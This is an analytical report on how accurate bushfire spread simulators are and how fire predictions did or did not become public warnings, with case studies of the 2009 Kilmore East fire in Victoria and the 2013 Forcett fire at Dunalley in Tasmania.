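By the mid-2010s Australian agencies were using several simulators, sometimes in several versions, and could not tell which was best. AFAC asked the Bureau of Meteorology to evaluate them. Fox-Hughes and colleagues describe the comparison, which tested Australis, four versions of Phoenix, three set-ups of Spark, and Prometheus on ten fires. Agency staff chose the fires, each of which had a known starting point or outline and a mapped final perimeter.

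The Bureau gave the simulators the official weather forecasts available at the time, not the weather that occurred. For nine of the ten fires, the forecast was from the day before. Each simulation used the hourly forecast for a single place, either the ignition point or the centre of the existing fire, however far the fire travelled. The researchers did not adjust the fuel or the weather to improve the results, except in one trial with a forecast that was clearly wrong.

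The study included a baseline run for each fire and varied ten inputs one at a time, including wind speed, wind direction, temperature, humidity and fuel. It tested 20 values of each input within the input's likely range of error, which made 201 runs per fire for Phoenix and Spark. It estimated the likely error in the weather from past differences between the forecasts and the readings at the three nearest weather stations. Australis and Prometheus needed manual operation, so they had far fewer runs. Prometheus ran on only one fire, in Tasmania, because the other states lacked fuel maps in its format.

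No simulator was best overall, and none did well on most of the fires. Fox-Hughes and colleagues published detailed results for the State Mine fire, which started in the Blue Mountains of New South Wales on 16 October 2013. All the simulators overestimated its rate of spread, and most also got its direction wrong. Because the simulators all erred the same way, the researchers suspect the weather forecast caused the errors, as its grid was coarse for such steep country. Australis had the best threat score, partly because its total burnt area was close to the real one, but Spark and the later versions of Phoenix had smaller direction errors. The State Mine fire is not a typical case, since the researchers chose it partly because the simulators performed alike on it and no program would look like the winner.

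Ten fires are too few to show which conditions favour which simulator, because the fires differed in vegetation, terrain, weather, duration and size all at once. Only two, Cobbler Road and Pinery, burned mainly in grass or crops, so if a simulator did better on those two, the reason could be the grass or a better wind forecast on those days. The 201 runs show how a forecast for one fire changes with its inputs, but all 201 are compared with the same real fire, so they add no evidence about other conditions. A convincing comparison would need many fires of each vegetation type in both mild and severe weather, but agencies had few fires with well-mapped progress.

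The programs have also changed since they were tested. The Bureau tested Spark at version 0.8.0, before any Australian agency had set it up for operational use. *Spark Operational*, a slide presentation on the national simulator by Bally, Hilton and colleagues, lists a cost-benefit analysis alongside the four-simulator test. The test alone could not have justified choosing Spark for its accuracy. In 2026, the US research institute UL FSRI and more than 40 partner organisations began comparing many kinds of wildfire risk model. Nicol (2026), in *Roadmap for Wildfire Risk Modeling Released by UL FSRI*, reported in November that the institute had published a roadmap.

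### Errors of speed

The largest test of a simulator on real fires is Cardil's *Performance of operational fire spread models in California*, which assessed Wildfire Analyst Enterprise. CAL FIRE, the state fire agency, had selected this software to simulate new fires automatically. The software uses Rothermel's 1972 equation and, for fires in the tree crowns, his 1991 equation. The observations came from FireGuard, a US government programme that maps fires from satellites and drones, often every 15 minutes.

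Cardil used FireGuard data to identify 1,853 Californian wildfires between October 2019 and November 2021. For each fire, the program started from the first mapped outline and simulated up to the first eight hours, using forecast weather on a two-kilometre grid and no adjustments by an analyst. Cardil compared the average speed of the simulated fire with that of the real one.

| Vegetation | Average error in speed | Tendency |
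|---|---|---|
| Shrub | 26% | Slightly too slow; wind speed made little difference |
| Grass | 38% | Slightly too slow overall, but biased in winds above 20 km/h |
| Grass and shrub | 39% | As for grass |
| Timber | 67% | Much too slow in most timber types, especially in light wind |
| All fires | 47% | Too slow on average |

Across all fires, the program tended to overestimate speed in strong wind and underestimate it in light wind. Moisture mattered less than vegetation and wind. In timber with winds above 30 kilometres an hour, the typical bias was small, probably because the program had switched to its equation for crown fire, but individual forecasts could still be very wrong. The large errors in timber are the most worrying because timber fires were also the fastest on average, at 0.66 kilometres an hour.

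Cardil reduced the timber error to 37 per cent by redesigning the fuel descriptions, but used the same fires that had revealed the problem, so the improvement needs testing on others. Cardil, who works for Technosylva, the program's maker, concludes that the program is accurate enough for use during fires. The study sets no limit beyond which a forecast would be unusable, so the measured errors cannot show whether it is.

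The California errors are consistent with older evidence. Cruz and Alexander (2013), in *Uncertainty associated with model predictions of surface and crown fire rates*, collected 49 sets of tests that compared a spread equation's predictions with fires not used to develop it. The tests covered 13 equations and 1,278 predictions, of which only 35 (3 per cent) came within 2.5 per cent of the observed speed. The average error in each set ranged from 20 to 310 per cent, and was between 51 and 75 per cent in about half the sets. For sets made up only of wildfires, it ranged from 33 to 59 per cent.

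The equations underestimated the fire's speed in 64 per cent of cases. In those cases the forecast speed was 49 per cent too low on average, so the fire moved about twice as fast as forecast. If such a forecast put a fire four hours from a town, it would arrive in about two. Where the equations overestimated the speed, they did so by 89 per cent on average.

Percentage error penalises overprediction more heavily than underprediction, so these two averages don't show that overprediction is the larger problem. If a fire moves at 3 kilometres an hour and the forecast is 1, the error is 67 per cent. If the fire moves at 1 and the forecast is 3, the error is 200 per cent. The error can never exceed 100 per cent for an underprediction but has no limit for an overprediction. A developer who adjusts a simulator to minimise its average percentage error will therefore tend to make its fires too slow,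 which is the more dangerous mistake for the people in their path.

Cruz and Alexander propose an error of 35 per cent either way as a reasonable standard for a spread equation. They intend it only for research with accurate inputs and expect larger errors during real fires. One of their arguments for the standard is weak because they treat one standard deviation as a 34.1 per cent departure from the mean, when 34.1 per cent is the share of cases between the mean and one standard deviation above it. A better argument is that 8 of the 49 sets met the standard, so good equations with good data can reach it.

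### Wrong inputs or a wrong model

A forecast may be wrong because someone gave the simulator the wrong wind or fuel type (input error) or because the simulator's equations describe the fire badly (model error). During a fire, an analyst can correct a wind value within minutes but cannot repair an equation, only switch to another or allow for its known bias. Most evaluations mix the two kinds of error. Cardil could not separate them, and Fox-Hughes and colleagues chose not to, because the agencies wanted to know how the simulators would perform with ordinary, imperfect data.

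Researchers can measure the effect of weather forecast errors by running the same fire simulator with forecast weather and again with observed weather. Penman, Ababei and colleagues (2020) did this with two simulators for conditions in Victoria, in *Effect of weather forecast errors on fire growth model projections*. Large errors in wind speed and temperature made the simulated fires too big, and large errors in wind direction put them in the wrong place. But as the fire weather became more severe, the runs with forecast weather produced fires that were too small.

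Finer weather forecasts do not always improve fire spread predictions. Louis and Matthews compared the Bureau's official six-kilometre forecast with an experimental 1.5-kilometre one, updated every hour. At Coolac, the later updates had a wind change arriving in time and gave a better fire shape than the official forecast. At Warrimoo, west of Sydney, on the same day, the official forecast had the sea breeze in the right place, but the experimental one put it on the wrong side of the fire. With the experimental forecast, the Phoenix fire model predicted a fire that followed the terrain instead of running with the wind.

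Errors in fuel data can be just as large. The fuel map for the Coolac fire listed most of the land as crops carrying 1.5 tonnes of fuel per hectare, while another layer, based on field observations, gave 4.5 tonnes for grassland in the district. When Louis and Matthews tripled the fuel load in Phoenix, the simulated fire spread about three times as fast and burned 12 times the area. Simulator users interviewed for Natural Hazards Research Australia named the availability and quality of input data more often than any other obstacle to good use.

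Model error is easiest to see where the inputs are good. Cruz and Alexander found two equations that researchers had tested on both wildfires and experimental fires, where conditions were carefully measured on site. One had an average error of 26 per cent on the experimental fires and 46 and 52 per cent on two sets of wildfires. The other's average error rose from 35 to 54 per cent. Much of the increase probably comes from poorer knowledge of the wind and fuel, although the wildfires were also faster and burned in drier, windier conditions. Some of the error on the experimental fires comes from unexplained variation in the fires themselves. Laboratory fires with identical fuel beds and constant conditions can still vary in speed by 20 per cent, so even a perfect equation could not predict every fire exactly.

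A consistent bias across many fires suggests that the error comes from the equation. Rothermel's 1991 crown-fire equation underpredicted the rate of spread in all 54 wildfire observations in one set, by an average of 59 per cent. A crown-fire equation published by Cruz and others in 2005 had a similar average error, 52 per cent on 57 observations, but overpredicted in 70 per cent of them. Cruz and Alexander (2014), in *Uncertainty in model predictions of wildland fire rate of spread*, list the 1991 equation among those that mostly or always underpredict. The Californian program uses the 1991 equation, which may partly explain why its timber forecasts are too slow. An analyst who knows that a crown-fire forecast comes from this equation has good reason to expect a faster fire than forecast.

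When several simulators with different equations all err in the same direction, as they did for the State Mine fire, a shared input is the more likely cause. The common error does not prove this, because Australian simulators also share some of their spread equations.

### Small changes that produce a different fire

Some variation in forecasts comes from differences too small to count as mistakes. Phoenix users reported that the predicted burnt area could change greatly when they moved the ignition point slightly, changed how often the program drew its outlines, or ran the same project on another computer. *PHOENIX Sensitivity Testing* (Kington, 2020), a technical note for users of version 4.1, describes about 11,000 test runs that reproduced all of these problems. The main cause was the way Phoenix models spotting. A slight change in the time or place of ignition changes where embers land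 and start new fires, and the difference grows as those fires spread. This affects the distance the fire travels more than its shape.

None of the remedies the testers tried reduced the variation enough for untrained users. The technical group responsible for Phoenix accepted some variation as normal, since real fires are also sensitive to chance, but it did not know whether Phoenix varies as much as real fires do. The note warns that any single run has "an unknown amount of inaccuracy" and recommends an ensemble of runs with slightly different ignition points. Two analysts can therefore produce different Phoenix maps of the same fire without either making an error.

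Other simulators show a similar sensitivity. DeCastro, Siems-Anderson and colleagues, in *Weather Research and Forecasting — Fire Simulated Burned Area and Propagation Direction Sensitivity*, ran 520 simulations of ten fires in Colorado in 2018, with 17 ignition points and three starting times for each fire. The ignition point strongly affected the burnt area and the direction of spread, and the starting time mattered less. In the first minutes of a fire, the ignition point may come from a caller's description of smoke, so operators can expect the map to change as reports improve.

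### Average scores and the worst day

An average over many fires mostly describes ordinary ones. The Californian fires moved at 0.55 kilometres an hour on average, and only about 19 of the 1,853, or one in a hundred, exceeded 2.91. The program could have failed badly on all 19, the fires that leave a town the least time, without much effect on the 47 per cent average. Caution is also warranted because Penman and colleagues found that using forecast weather produced predicted fires that were too small on the most dangerous days.

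Good spread equations can work on fires much faster than those they were built from, though with errors of about 50 per cent. Cruz and Alexander compared two equations on experimental fires and wildfires. The equations came from fires no faster than 3.1 and 1.4 kilometres an hour, but on wildfires that reached 6.4 and 10.5 kilometres an hour they did not generally predict too slow a spread. On the worst days, the weather inputs and the processes that simulators leave out, such as mass spotting, are probably larger sources of error than the equations.

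Evaluations also differ from real use because analysts correct the runs against observations during a fire and evaluators do not. Cardil expects such corrections to reduce the errors greatly, which is plausible, but the Californian study did not measure their effect. However, evaluators usually know where the fire started, and they choose fires with good records. An analyst may therefore do worse than the published scores with 20 minutes and an uncertain ignition point, but much better after watching the fire for three hours.

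The scores also leave out when the fire arrives. Most evaluators compare the predicted and actual burnt areas at the end of the simulation, so two forecasts that show a town burnt by six o'clock get the same credit for it, even if one had the fire arriving at three and the other at half past five. That difference matters more to the people deciding when to warn the town than most of the hectares in the threat score, which gives a burnt hectare of paddock the same weight as a burnt hectare of houses.

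## Black Saturday 2009: accurate predictions that did not become warnings

Accuracy scores measure how well a forecast matches a fire, not whether anyone received it in time. On Black Saturday, 7 February 2009, bushfires in Victoria, Australia, killed 173 people, 119 of them in the Kilmore East fire north of Melbourne. By mid-afternoon, officers had correctly predicted that this fire would reach most of the places where its victims died. Public warnings for these places came late or not at all.

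A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to call witnesses, spent 155 days hearing evidence about the fires. Its *Final Report* (Teague, McLeod and Pascoe, 2010) includes a chapter, *The Kilmore East Fire*, that reconstructs that fire from witness statements, logs and telephone records. The record is good on who sent which message and when, but weaker on what people told each other by telephone, because that depends on their memories.

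Two agencies fought the fires. The Country Fire Authority (CFA) normally supplied the incident controller for fires that started on private land, and the Department of Sustainability and Environment (DSE) for those that started on public land. Each large fire had an incident control centre, and under the procedures of the day only its controller could authorise public warnings about the fire. The chiefs of both agencies worked from the integrated Emergency Coordination Centre, a shared state centre in Melbourne.

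### Two control centres

The fire started at about 11:47, when a power line failed on a hilltop at Kilmore East. The north-westerly wind reached 72 kilometres an hour that afternoon, and the temperature reached 42.5°C. Crews could not contain the fire even in its first minutes. The agencies assigned control to Kilmore fire station, one of 20 centres they had designated in advance for the most serious fires.

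The CFA's chief officer, Russell Rees, believed that Kilmore had a full team in position, but it had none. The local brigade captain, Gregory Murphy, took control at 13:05, although he was not qualified to manage a fire of this size. He appointed people to posts as they arrived. A fully qualified controller reached Kilmore at 16:30.

Kangaroo Ground, about 50 kilometres to the south, had a permanent control centre with a full team ready. Its controller, Jason Lawrence, and his deputy, Rocky Barca, watched the Kilmore East fire come towards their area but had no authority over it.

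### From the first prediction to the website

At about 14:40, before the fire had reached the forested Mount Disappointment, Barca worked out which places lay in its path. He named Humevale, Strathewen, St Andrews, Kinglake, Kinglake West, Flowerdale and Steels Creek, along with the country around them. By the death tolls in *The Kilmore East Fire*, 100 of the 119 people killed died in places he had named, counting Kinglake Central as part of Kinglake. Barca could not reach Murphy or the regional operations manager, and he found that nobody had issued a threat message, the CFA's term for a public warning. He asked an information officer to write one.

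The draft was ready at 15:02. It listed sixteen communities that the fire might affect, including Kinglake, Kinglake West, Strathewen, Arthurs Creek and St Andrews, and the Commission later called it accurate and timely. Lawrence did not release it. He explained that Kilmore controlled the fire and "it was their responsibility to issue those messages". The draft left out three places in Barca's prediction, Humevale, Steels Creek and Flowerdale, where 17 people died. People died in five of the sixteen communities it listed, so it would probably have been a false alarm for some of the others.

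Kangaroo Ground could not get Kilmore's approval by telephone. Its staff called Kilmore's advertised number 14 times between 13:54 and 17:35, and every call failed. Of the 530 calls to Kilmore from 13:00 that day until noon the next, 64 per cent did not get through.

But bad telephone lines do not fully explain the delay, because Murphy spoke to Barca just before 16:00 and to Lawrence shortly afterwards. Murphy told the Commission that neither man mentioned the fires starting at St Andrews and Strathewen, or the threat messages awaiting his approval. *Black Saturday*, Kissane's report on the Commission's interim findings for the Melbourne newspaper The Age, quotes Barca's log for 16:00, "Kinglake needs threat message ASAP . . . CFA in a mess." Either Murphy, who was also briefing each new arrival in the room, forgot part of what he heard, or the two officers who most wanted the warning released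 spoke to him without asking him to approve it.

Kangaroo Ground staff asked their own regional manager several times to transfer control of the fire to a better-prepared centre. Each time he told them that Kilmore would keep control, which it did until 05:42 the next morning. Soon after 16:00, according to Kissane, Kangaroo Ground briefed the power company SP AusNet on the risk that the fire would reach Kinglake and damage its lines. Procedure allowed that briefing but did not allow Kangaroo Ground to warn the people of Kinglake.

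Kilmore had by then reached a similar prediction. Its information officer, Leonie Hunter, had arrived at about 15:30 and had a desk away from the rest of the team, with no computer or printer. At 16:10 she began an urgent threat message for Kinglake, Humevale, Upper Plenty and other communities, but the fax machine did not work. According to Kissane, somebody emailed the message to the regional centre at Seymour at 16:24, and it went from there to the state centre and to the ABC, the public broadcaster. A CFA officer read it on ABC radio at 16:43, and most people in Kinglake could have received the warning only from that broadcast. The station did not repeat it, possibly because its announcers relied on the CFA website, where nobody posted it.

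Kangaroo Ground received its first reports of casualties at 17:00. At 17:20 Lawrence, still unable to reach Kilmore, authorised an urgent threat message for the communities in the 15:02 draft. This broke operational procedure, and he did not tell Barca. He had held back the same prediction for more than two hours, but was now willing to act on it without permission.

A message timed at 17:20 reached the state centre at 17:41, and staff there posted it on the CFA website at 17:55, five minutes after it was due for review. It was probably Lawrence's message, but Kissane writes that the posted message came from Kilmore, so each centre may have sent one.

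The table compares these times with the first reports of fire near each place. The arrival times are approximate, and the main front reached some places later, when the wind changed that evening.

| Place | First fire close by | Time after Barca's prediction | Compared with the 17:55 posting | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humevale | 15:15 | 35 minutes | 2 h 40 min before it | 6 |
| Kinglake West | 15:30 | 50 minutes | 2 h 25 min before it | 16 |
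| Strathewen and St Andrews | 15:30 to 17:30 | 50 min to 2 h 50 min | 25 min to 2 h 25 min before it | 36 |
| Kinglake and Kinglake Central | 17:45 (heavy ember attack) | About 3 hours | 10 minutes before it | 31 |
| Flowerdale | 19:40 | 5 hours | 1 h 45 min after it | 1 |

If Lawrence had released the draft at 15:02, Kinglake West would have had about half an hour's warning and Kinglake more than two and a half hours. Half an hour is very little time to decide to leave, pack a car and drive out through forest. The draft could therefore have helped Kinglake much more than Kinglake West, where embers had started fires far ahead of the front. Observers reported such fires up to 22 kilometres ahead around Strathewen and St Andrews, much farther than the spread equations described earlier allow for.

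### Why only one centre could warn

The rule that Lawrence broke is sensible because residents may receive contradictory advice if several centres issue warnings about one fire, and the centre in charge normally knows the most about its fire. The CFA's state duty officer reasoned similarly. He authorised a number of warnings that day without checking their contents because he thought he should not "second-guess" information from the field.

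The reasoning assumes that the controller in charge is well informed and that other officers can reach him. Neither was true at Kilmore. Rees told the Commission that a centre in difficulty could take its concerns to the regional managers, but Kangaroo Ground was in touch with its region throughout and the warnings still did not go out.

Kangaroo Ground issued a "red flag" warning to crews about the dangerous wind change without asking Kilmore, because procedure put firefighters' safety above the division of control. The Commission thought the same exception should apply to public warnings, and Victoria has since changed the rules on who may issue them.

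### Maps drawn by hand

The state centre had its own fire prediction team, made up of Kevin Tolhurst, co-developer of Phoenix, and two colleagues, who drew their maps by hand. Teague and colleagues report that DSE tested Phoenix during the following season, 2009–10. On the Commission's account, nobody on 7 February had a simulator's forecast to follow or override. The Phoenix scores given earlier for five of that day's fires come from runs that researchers made afterwards.

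According to World Socialist Web Site (2009), a political news site that covered the hearings, officials asked for a map of the Kilmore East fire at 14:00. The team finished drawing it at about 16:50, and somebody digitised and emailed it to local control centres at 18:17. By then the fire had burned through most of the communities in its path.

Tolhurst told the Commission that his team could make a map within half an hour if it had the information, but on the day a map took up to four hours because the team had to hunt for facts. Kissane reports in *Fires Royal Commission* that one reason was the team's location. Until January it had sat in a room directly off the control centre, but the agencies had since moved it to a back room, where it could no longer overhear what was going on. Nobody told the team that an aircraft had already made an infrared scan of the fire, although forecasters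 need to know where a fire is to predict its spread. Tolhurst said that the centre saw his team as "a bit of an add-on", according to the World Socialist Web Site.

Sharing the finished map took almost another hour and a half. The agencies' mapping system, FireMap, had no template for predictions, so other offices could not open the hand-drawn maps in it. Teague and colleagues found that staff had trouble sharing the maps even within the state centre.

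Barca's list of towns was cruder than a map, with no outlines and, as far as the Commission records, no arrival times. But it was ready more than two hours before the specialists finished their map, and it was good enough to write a warning from.

The state centre's maps never reached Kilmore, according to *The Kilmore East Fire*. The controller there did not know the state centre could supply them, and his staff had no internet access to view them. The 18:17 email may have gone only to other centres, or it may have reached Kilmore but nobody opened it. Norm Golgerth, an emergency officer for the shire of Nillumbik, could not get information any other way that evening, so he went to Kangaroo Ground in person and came back with a prediction map.

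Even at 18:17 the map could have been useful in some places. Fire did not appear at Flowerdale until about 19:40, and it reached Hazeldene, where ten people died, during the night.

The team's map of the Murrindindi fire, which destroyed the town of Marysville that evening, went out even later. Officials asked for it at 15:30 and the team finished it at 17:45, but the digital version went out at 21:17, more than two hours after the fire had reached Marysville. These times suggest that the map had been drawn before the fire arrived but nobody had sent it. The controller of that fire did not know about the state team either.

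Other controllers used hand methods well on the same day, so those methods were not the obstacle. At the Redesdale fire, near Bendigo, qualified staff from both agencies were in place before any fire started. They plotted the likely path themselves, before and after ignition, and Teague and colleagues credit them with timely warnings. Two and a half hours after hearing of the fire, they had a written summary of where it was, where it was going and which towns it was near. The comparison is a little unfair because Redesdale was a much smaller fire than Kilmore East, but Redesdale had the prediction and the authority to warn in the same room, unlike Kilmore East.

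### The chief officer's testimony

Rees used no prediction map on 7 February. According to the 2009 Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2009) for 10 June, he explained that he had marked the major fires with circles or rough shapes on a map of the whole state on his office wall. The map was too small for drawing a fire's path, but he had in his mind "a rough prediction about where I thought that fire might go". The map disappeared after the fires, so nobody could compare it with what happened.

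The Commission's counsel, Jack Rush, suggested to Rees that he needed predictions to deploy crews. Rees agreed that he needed a general one. He was concerned with how long each fire would last, particularly which fires would need crews for days and which would be in the mopping-up stage when cooler weather came on 8 February. For that purpose, he said, "I felt I had enough knowledge". Deploying crews against a single fire was up to its controller and the region, while he was working at "a state strategic level". When Rush asked whether he had overseen warnings as one of his key strategic matters, Rees answered, "Not directly. It is part of the overall view." New Matilda (2009), an Australian online magazine, quotes the same reason, "the need for a state overview", for not looking at maps of the Kilmore East fire.

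Rees told the Commission that he risked "losing focus" by going into the detail of one fire. This argument has some merit. A chief officer with several major fires burning cannot direct each of them, and a map of one fire's hourly progress is of limited help in deciding how many crews the state will need on Monday. Teague and colleagues accepted that Rees and his counterpart at DSE, Ewan Waller, should not have taken direct control while the teams below them were working properly, but they criticised Rees for not finding out whether the teams were. He spoke to no controller of any major fire and did not read the warnings for Kilmore East. Without a prediction map, he could not have judged those warnings even if he had read them. The commissioners answered his concern about focus by saying that little was of greater strategic importance that afternoon than following the coming wind change.

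There was no prediction map of the Kilmore East fire until about 16:50, so Rees's failure during the critical hours was that he did not ask for one. The Commission framed its remedy the same way, listing steps that the chief officers could have taken with the staff they had: obtain a prediction map and a list of warnings for each fire, check that every community in the predicted path had received a warning, check that the warnings allowed for forecast wind changes, and issue any that were missing. Each step takes minutes once the map exists, and comparing the map with the list would have shown immediately that Kinglake was in the predicted path but not on the list.

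Other people at the state centre knew enough to be alarmed. The CFA's state coordinator predicted the fires' paths himself during the afternoon, but he left it to others to monitor the worst fires and took no steps to ensure that suitable warnings went out. In briefings that began at about 15:30, officials told the Chief Commissioner of Police, Christine Nixon, that the Kilmore East fire could kill people in at least Strathewen, where 22 people died.

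### The wind change that the warnings left out

Everyone in charge on 7 February knew that a south-westerly wind change was coming. This kind of change turns a fire's flank into its new front. The change crossed the Kilmore East fire between about 17:40 and 19:00, and the eastern flank, which stretched from Clonbinane to Chum Creek, began to run north and north-east through Kinglake and towards Flowerdale.

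The warnings that the control centres prepared did not allow for this. Rees told the Commission that they should have mentioned the wind change "as a routine". Waller conceded that they had not conveyed its significance, and said that doing so was the responsibility of the incident management teams. When the change moved across the state sooner than expected, the two chief officers told staff to issue a public warning about it, which staff wrote but nobody issued.

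Fifteen of the 119 deaths were in Hazeldene, Flowerdale, Toolangi, Reedy Creek and Strath Creek, where the damage came after the wind change. These places had the longest lead time. The first fire reached Flowerdale more than four and a half hours after staff at Kangaroo Ground drafted their warning. Barca had named Flowerdale at 14:40, so his prediction may have allowed for the wind change, but the 15:02 draft did not mention the town.

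Because the warnings omitted the wind change, they were more reassuring than the forecast they should have been based on. This would count as an override if someone had considered the wind change and decided that it did not matter, but the Commission found no such decision. At Traralgon, where a team was managing another of the day's fires, the wind information had not reached the people who drew the prediction maps.

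### Unseen or unauthorised

In the Commission's account of the Kilmore East fire, nobody read a prediction, judged the danger to be smaller and withheld a warning for that reason. Lawrence believed the prediction but thought another centre had to announce it. Murphy said he never heard of Kangaroo Ground's drafts. The staff who should have put Kilmore's 16:10 message on the website seem to have overlooked it. Rees came closest to an override, because he relied on his own mental picture when he could have asked for a map, but he had not seen a map he could disagree with.

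Lawrence released the warning at 17:20 to tell people what the prediction had indicated since 14:40. In doing so he broke a procedure about who could issue warnings, the one clear breach of the rules in this case, but he was following the forecast. The people at Kangaroo Ground already trusted their predictions, so more trust among controllers would have helped little that afternoon, except perhaps by leading Rees to ask for predictions.

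Nobody can say how many lives an earlier warning would have saved. Publishing one would not have guaranteed that people received it. The 2009 Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's *Interim report* found that residents had difficulty opening the official websites and that about 80 per cent of calls to the state's bushfire information line went unanswered. Some people who received the warning would have waited to act. At the hearing on 10 June, Rush read Rees a 2004 conference paper by a CFA employee, and Rees agreed with its argument that the least prepared residents do not act until they see embers, flames or fire crews nearby.

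But residents and crews also draw conclusions when no warning comes. Kinglake West was first on the list of communities in the 15:02 draft. Karen Barrow, second lieutenant of its fire brigade, heard nothing from either control centre that day. She told the Commission that this silence "gave me a false sense of security" and that she was making decisions that could have led to more deaths among residents and her own crew.

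## What inquiries into later fires found about the use of forecasts

Commanders on Black Saturday had no simulator forecast to follow or override, but senior officers in Tasmania had one four years later. On the evening of 3 January 2013, a simulation showed a bushfire reaching the town of Dunalley at 3 pm the next day, and the fire arrived at about 3.25 pm. The official Tasmanian Bushfires Inquiry printed the forecast map beside a map of the fire's actual position. It also established the times of the main briefings and warnings, so readers can trace the forecast from the simulation to the town.

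### The Dunalley forecast

The fire started at about 2 pm on 3 January at Forcett, north-west of Dunalley. Occupants of a property there had lit a campfire inside an old tree stump six days earlier and believed they had put it out. By 5.35 pm the fire had travelled 5.9 kilometres and covered about 506 hectares. A few crews patrolled it overnight. The Bureau of Meteorology had been in touch with the Tasmania Fire Service since 31 December about the weather due on 4 January. The fire danger forecast for the south-east that day was Extreme, the second-highest rating.

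That evening the fire service ran Phoenix on the Forcett fire. Its chief officer told the inquiry that this was the first time the service had used predictive mapping operationally. The simulated fire ran south-east to Dunalley, and the real fire took the same path. It crossed the Arthur Highway between noon and 12.30 pm, grew from about 1,600 to 5,800 hectares in the next two hours, and showered the town with embers as it arrived.

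Jon Marsden-Smedley, a fire researcher who reported on the fires for the service, found that Phoenix predicted the speed of the fires' heads well, if slightly too fast, but greatly underestimated how fast their flanks, or sides, spread. After the Forcett fire had passed through Dunalley, its south-western flank spread towards Connellys Marsh and Primrose Sands. The errors on the flanks would have lowered the forecast's threat score, even though the forecast correctly put Dunalley in the fire's path.

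Nobody could have known on 3 January that the forecast would be wrong by only 25 minutes, but a decision to warn Dunalley did not need that much accuracy. If the fire had run at half the simulated speed from midday, it would have reached the town at about 6 pm, when the fire danger was still Severe at every weather station with a reading. The warning would have been a false alarm only if the forecast direction had been badly wrong or crews had stopped the fire.

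There was also reason to think the forecast was too mild. Phoenix does not account for atmospheric stability, and in unstable air a fire tends to build a tall smoke column that draws in more wind. Marsden-Smedley uses the Continuous Haines Index, which measures instability on a scale from 0 to 13, and expects models to underestimate fires at values between 8 and 10. At Hobart Airport the index stood at 9.5 at 10 am on 4 January. Phoenix predicted that the head of the fire would move slightly faster than it did, so his expectation held only for the flanks. He gave the inquiry these thresholds after the fires, so officers could not have applied them on the day.

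### Who saw the forecast

According to the Tasmanian Bushfires Inquiry, on the evening of 3 January senior fire officers discussed whether to use the simulation to warn communities. The warnings that followed covered only places near the fire, around Copping, although the simulation showed that communities farther south faced most of the threat. The inquiry doubted that the simulation had influenced these warnings.

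The forecast reached the top of the emergency services. The State Controller, a deputy police commissioner then acting as commissioner, knew of it that evening. The fire service described the modelling to members of the regional emergency committee at 8.30 the next morning, and at 10 am to the group that advised the state on emergencies.

The people running the response to the Forcett fire made little or no use of the forecast. The incident management team, based at Cambridge, had left only a skeleton crew on duty from 9 or 10 pm. Its controller told the Tasmanian Bushfires Inquiry that he took over the fire at about 8 am, and agreed that the team should have done so earlier. He then began a formal action plan, which usually took three or four hours to write, and approved it at 1 pm, after the fire had crossed the highway. The team did not use the service's one-page form for a quicker plan,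 and does not appear to have used the simulation. A police inspector running the police response from Bellerive also seems not to have received the forecast properly, perhaps because his district commander was busy with committee meetings.

The fire service's rules also tied warnings to the current state of the fire. Its six operational priorities put warnings first, but the priorities applied only to fires burning out of control. On the morning of 4 January the fire was not yet out of control, and the fire commander was focused on putting it out. Cloud kept fire danger ratings across the south-east mostly low or moderate until late morning. A commander who waited until the fire was out of control to consider warnings could not use a forecast that this would happen by the afternoon.

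The service's warning procedures also included a table that matched a numbered message template to each combination of fire danger rating and time before the fire would reach a community. For a day rated Extreme, it gave one template for a fire 6 to 24 hours away, another for 2 to 6 hours and a third for less than 2. The simulation supplied the arrival time the table required. With arrival at 3 pm, Dunalley qualified for the first template on the evening of 3 January, the second from 9 am the next day and the third from 1 pm. The templates were only a guide, but officers could have used them to act on the forecast without inventing a procedure.

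### What Dunalley was told

| Time on 4 January | Event |
|---|---|
| 11.52 am | Police close the Arthur Highway because of the fire |
| 12.25 pm | A "Watch and Act" message, the middle of three levels, lists Dunalley among places the fire could affect within three hours |
| 2.25 pm | A message at the highest level names Dunalley; automated telephone alerts begin for nearby places, but not for Dunalley |
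| About 3.00 pm | Forecast arrival of the fire; police start moving people to the Dunalley hotel |
| 3.08 pm | Telephone alerts for Dunalley begin, and continue until 4.08 pm |
| 3.25 pm | The fire reaches Dunalley |

The 12.25 pm message was accurate, since the fire arrived exactly three hours later. Anyone who heard and understood it had time to leave. But it said only that the fire had "potential to impact" Dunalley, and the Tasmanian Bushfires Inquiry criticised both words as unlikely to prompt people to act. The inquiry also thought the service could have moved to the highest warning level between 12.25 and 2.25 pm. The telephone alerts for Dunalley started 17 minutes before the fire reached it, and some people received theirs after they had fled to the hotel.

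Police and fire crews made up for some of the lost time by going through the town to tell people to shelter at the hotel or drive south. Crews then defended the hotel while the fire passed. The fires killed nobody, although a firefighter from Victoria died of natural causes during the operation. The Forcett fire destroyed or seriously damaged 193 homes and 186 other buildings.

Officials also had the forecast but did not decide in time what to do about the Arthur Highway, the only main road to the peninsulas beyond Dunalley. The fire service expected the fire to cut it. At 10 am the state's advisory group discussed closing the road in advance, which would have kept visitors out of danger but hurt tourist businesses. Police expected a decision at 1 pm, but the fire forced them to close the road more than an hour earlier. By then it was too late to reduce the traffic much, and police later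 escorted about 1,500 vehicles off the peninsulas. The law may have contributed to the delay. Police could close a road that was dangerous or near a fire, but the state's emergency powers did not appear to cover an emergency that threatened but had not yet begun.

### Whether officers overrode it

The fire officers who discussed the simulation but left Dunalley out of the early warnings overrode it in favour of a more reassuring view. The incident management team apparently never considered the forecast, and so did not override it. The forecast at Dunalley had reached officials with ample authority to publish it, unlike at Kilmore East, where the officers with the best prediction lacked that authority.

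The Tasmanian Bushfires Inquiry links the failure to doubts about the modelling's reliability. Those doubts were reasonable up to a point, because the service had never relied on such a forecast and had no record of its own to judge it by. Marsden-Smedley's comparisons could have helped, but they came afterwards. He tested another model, Project Vesta, on nine fires and found a very close fit for eight, but a large error for the Lake Repulse fire, which burned on the same two days as the Forcett fire. He suspected that the overnight wind recorded at the nearest weather stations did not represent the wind at the fire.

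The inquiry also considered whether officers had hoped that crews would contain the Forcett fire before the weather worsened, and thought this unlikely. The officer in charge on 3 January had already rejected back-burning (burning the vegetation ahead of a fire to stop it), partly because he had only enough people for patrols that night. Patrols alone gave officers little reason to discount a forecast of where the fire would run.

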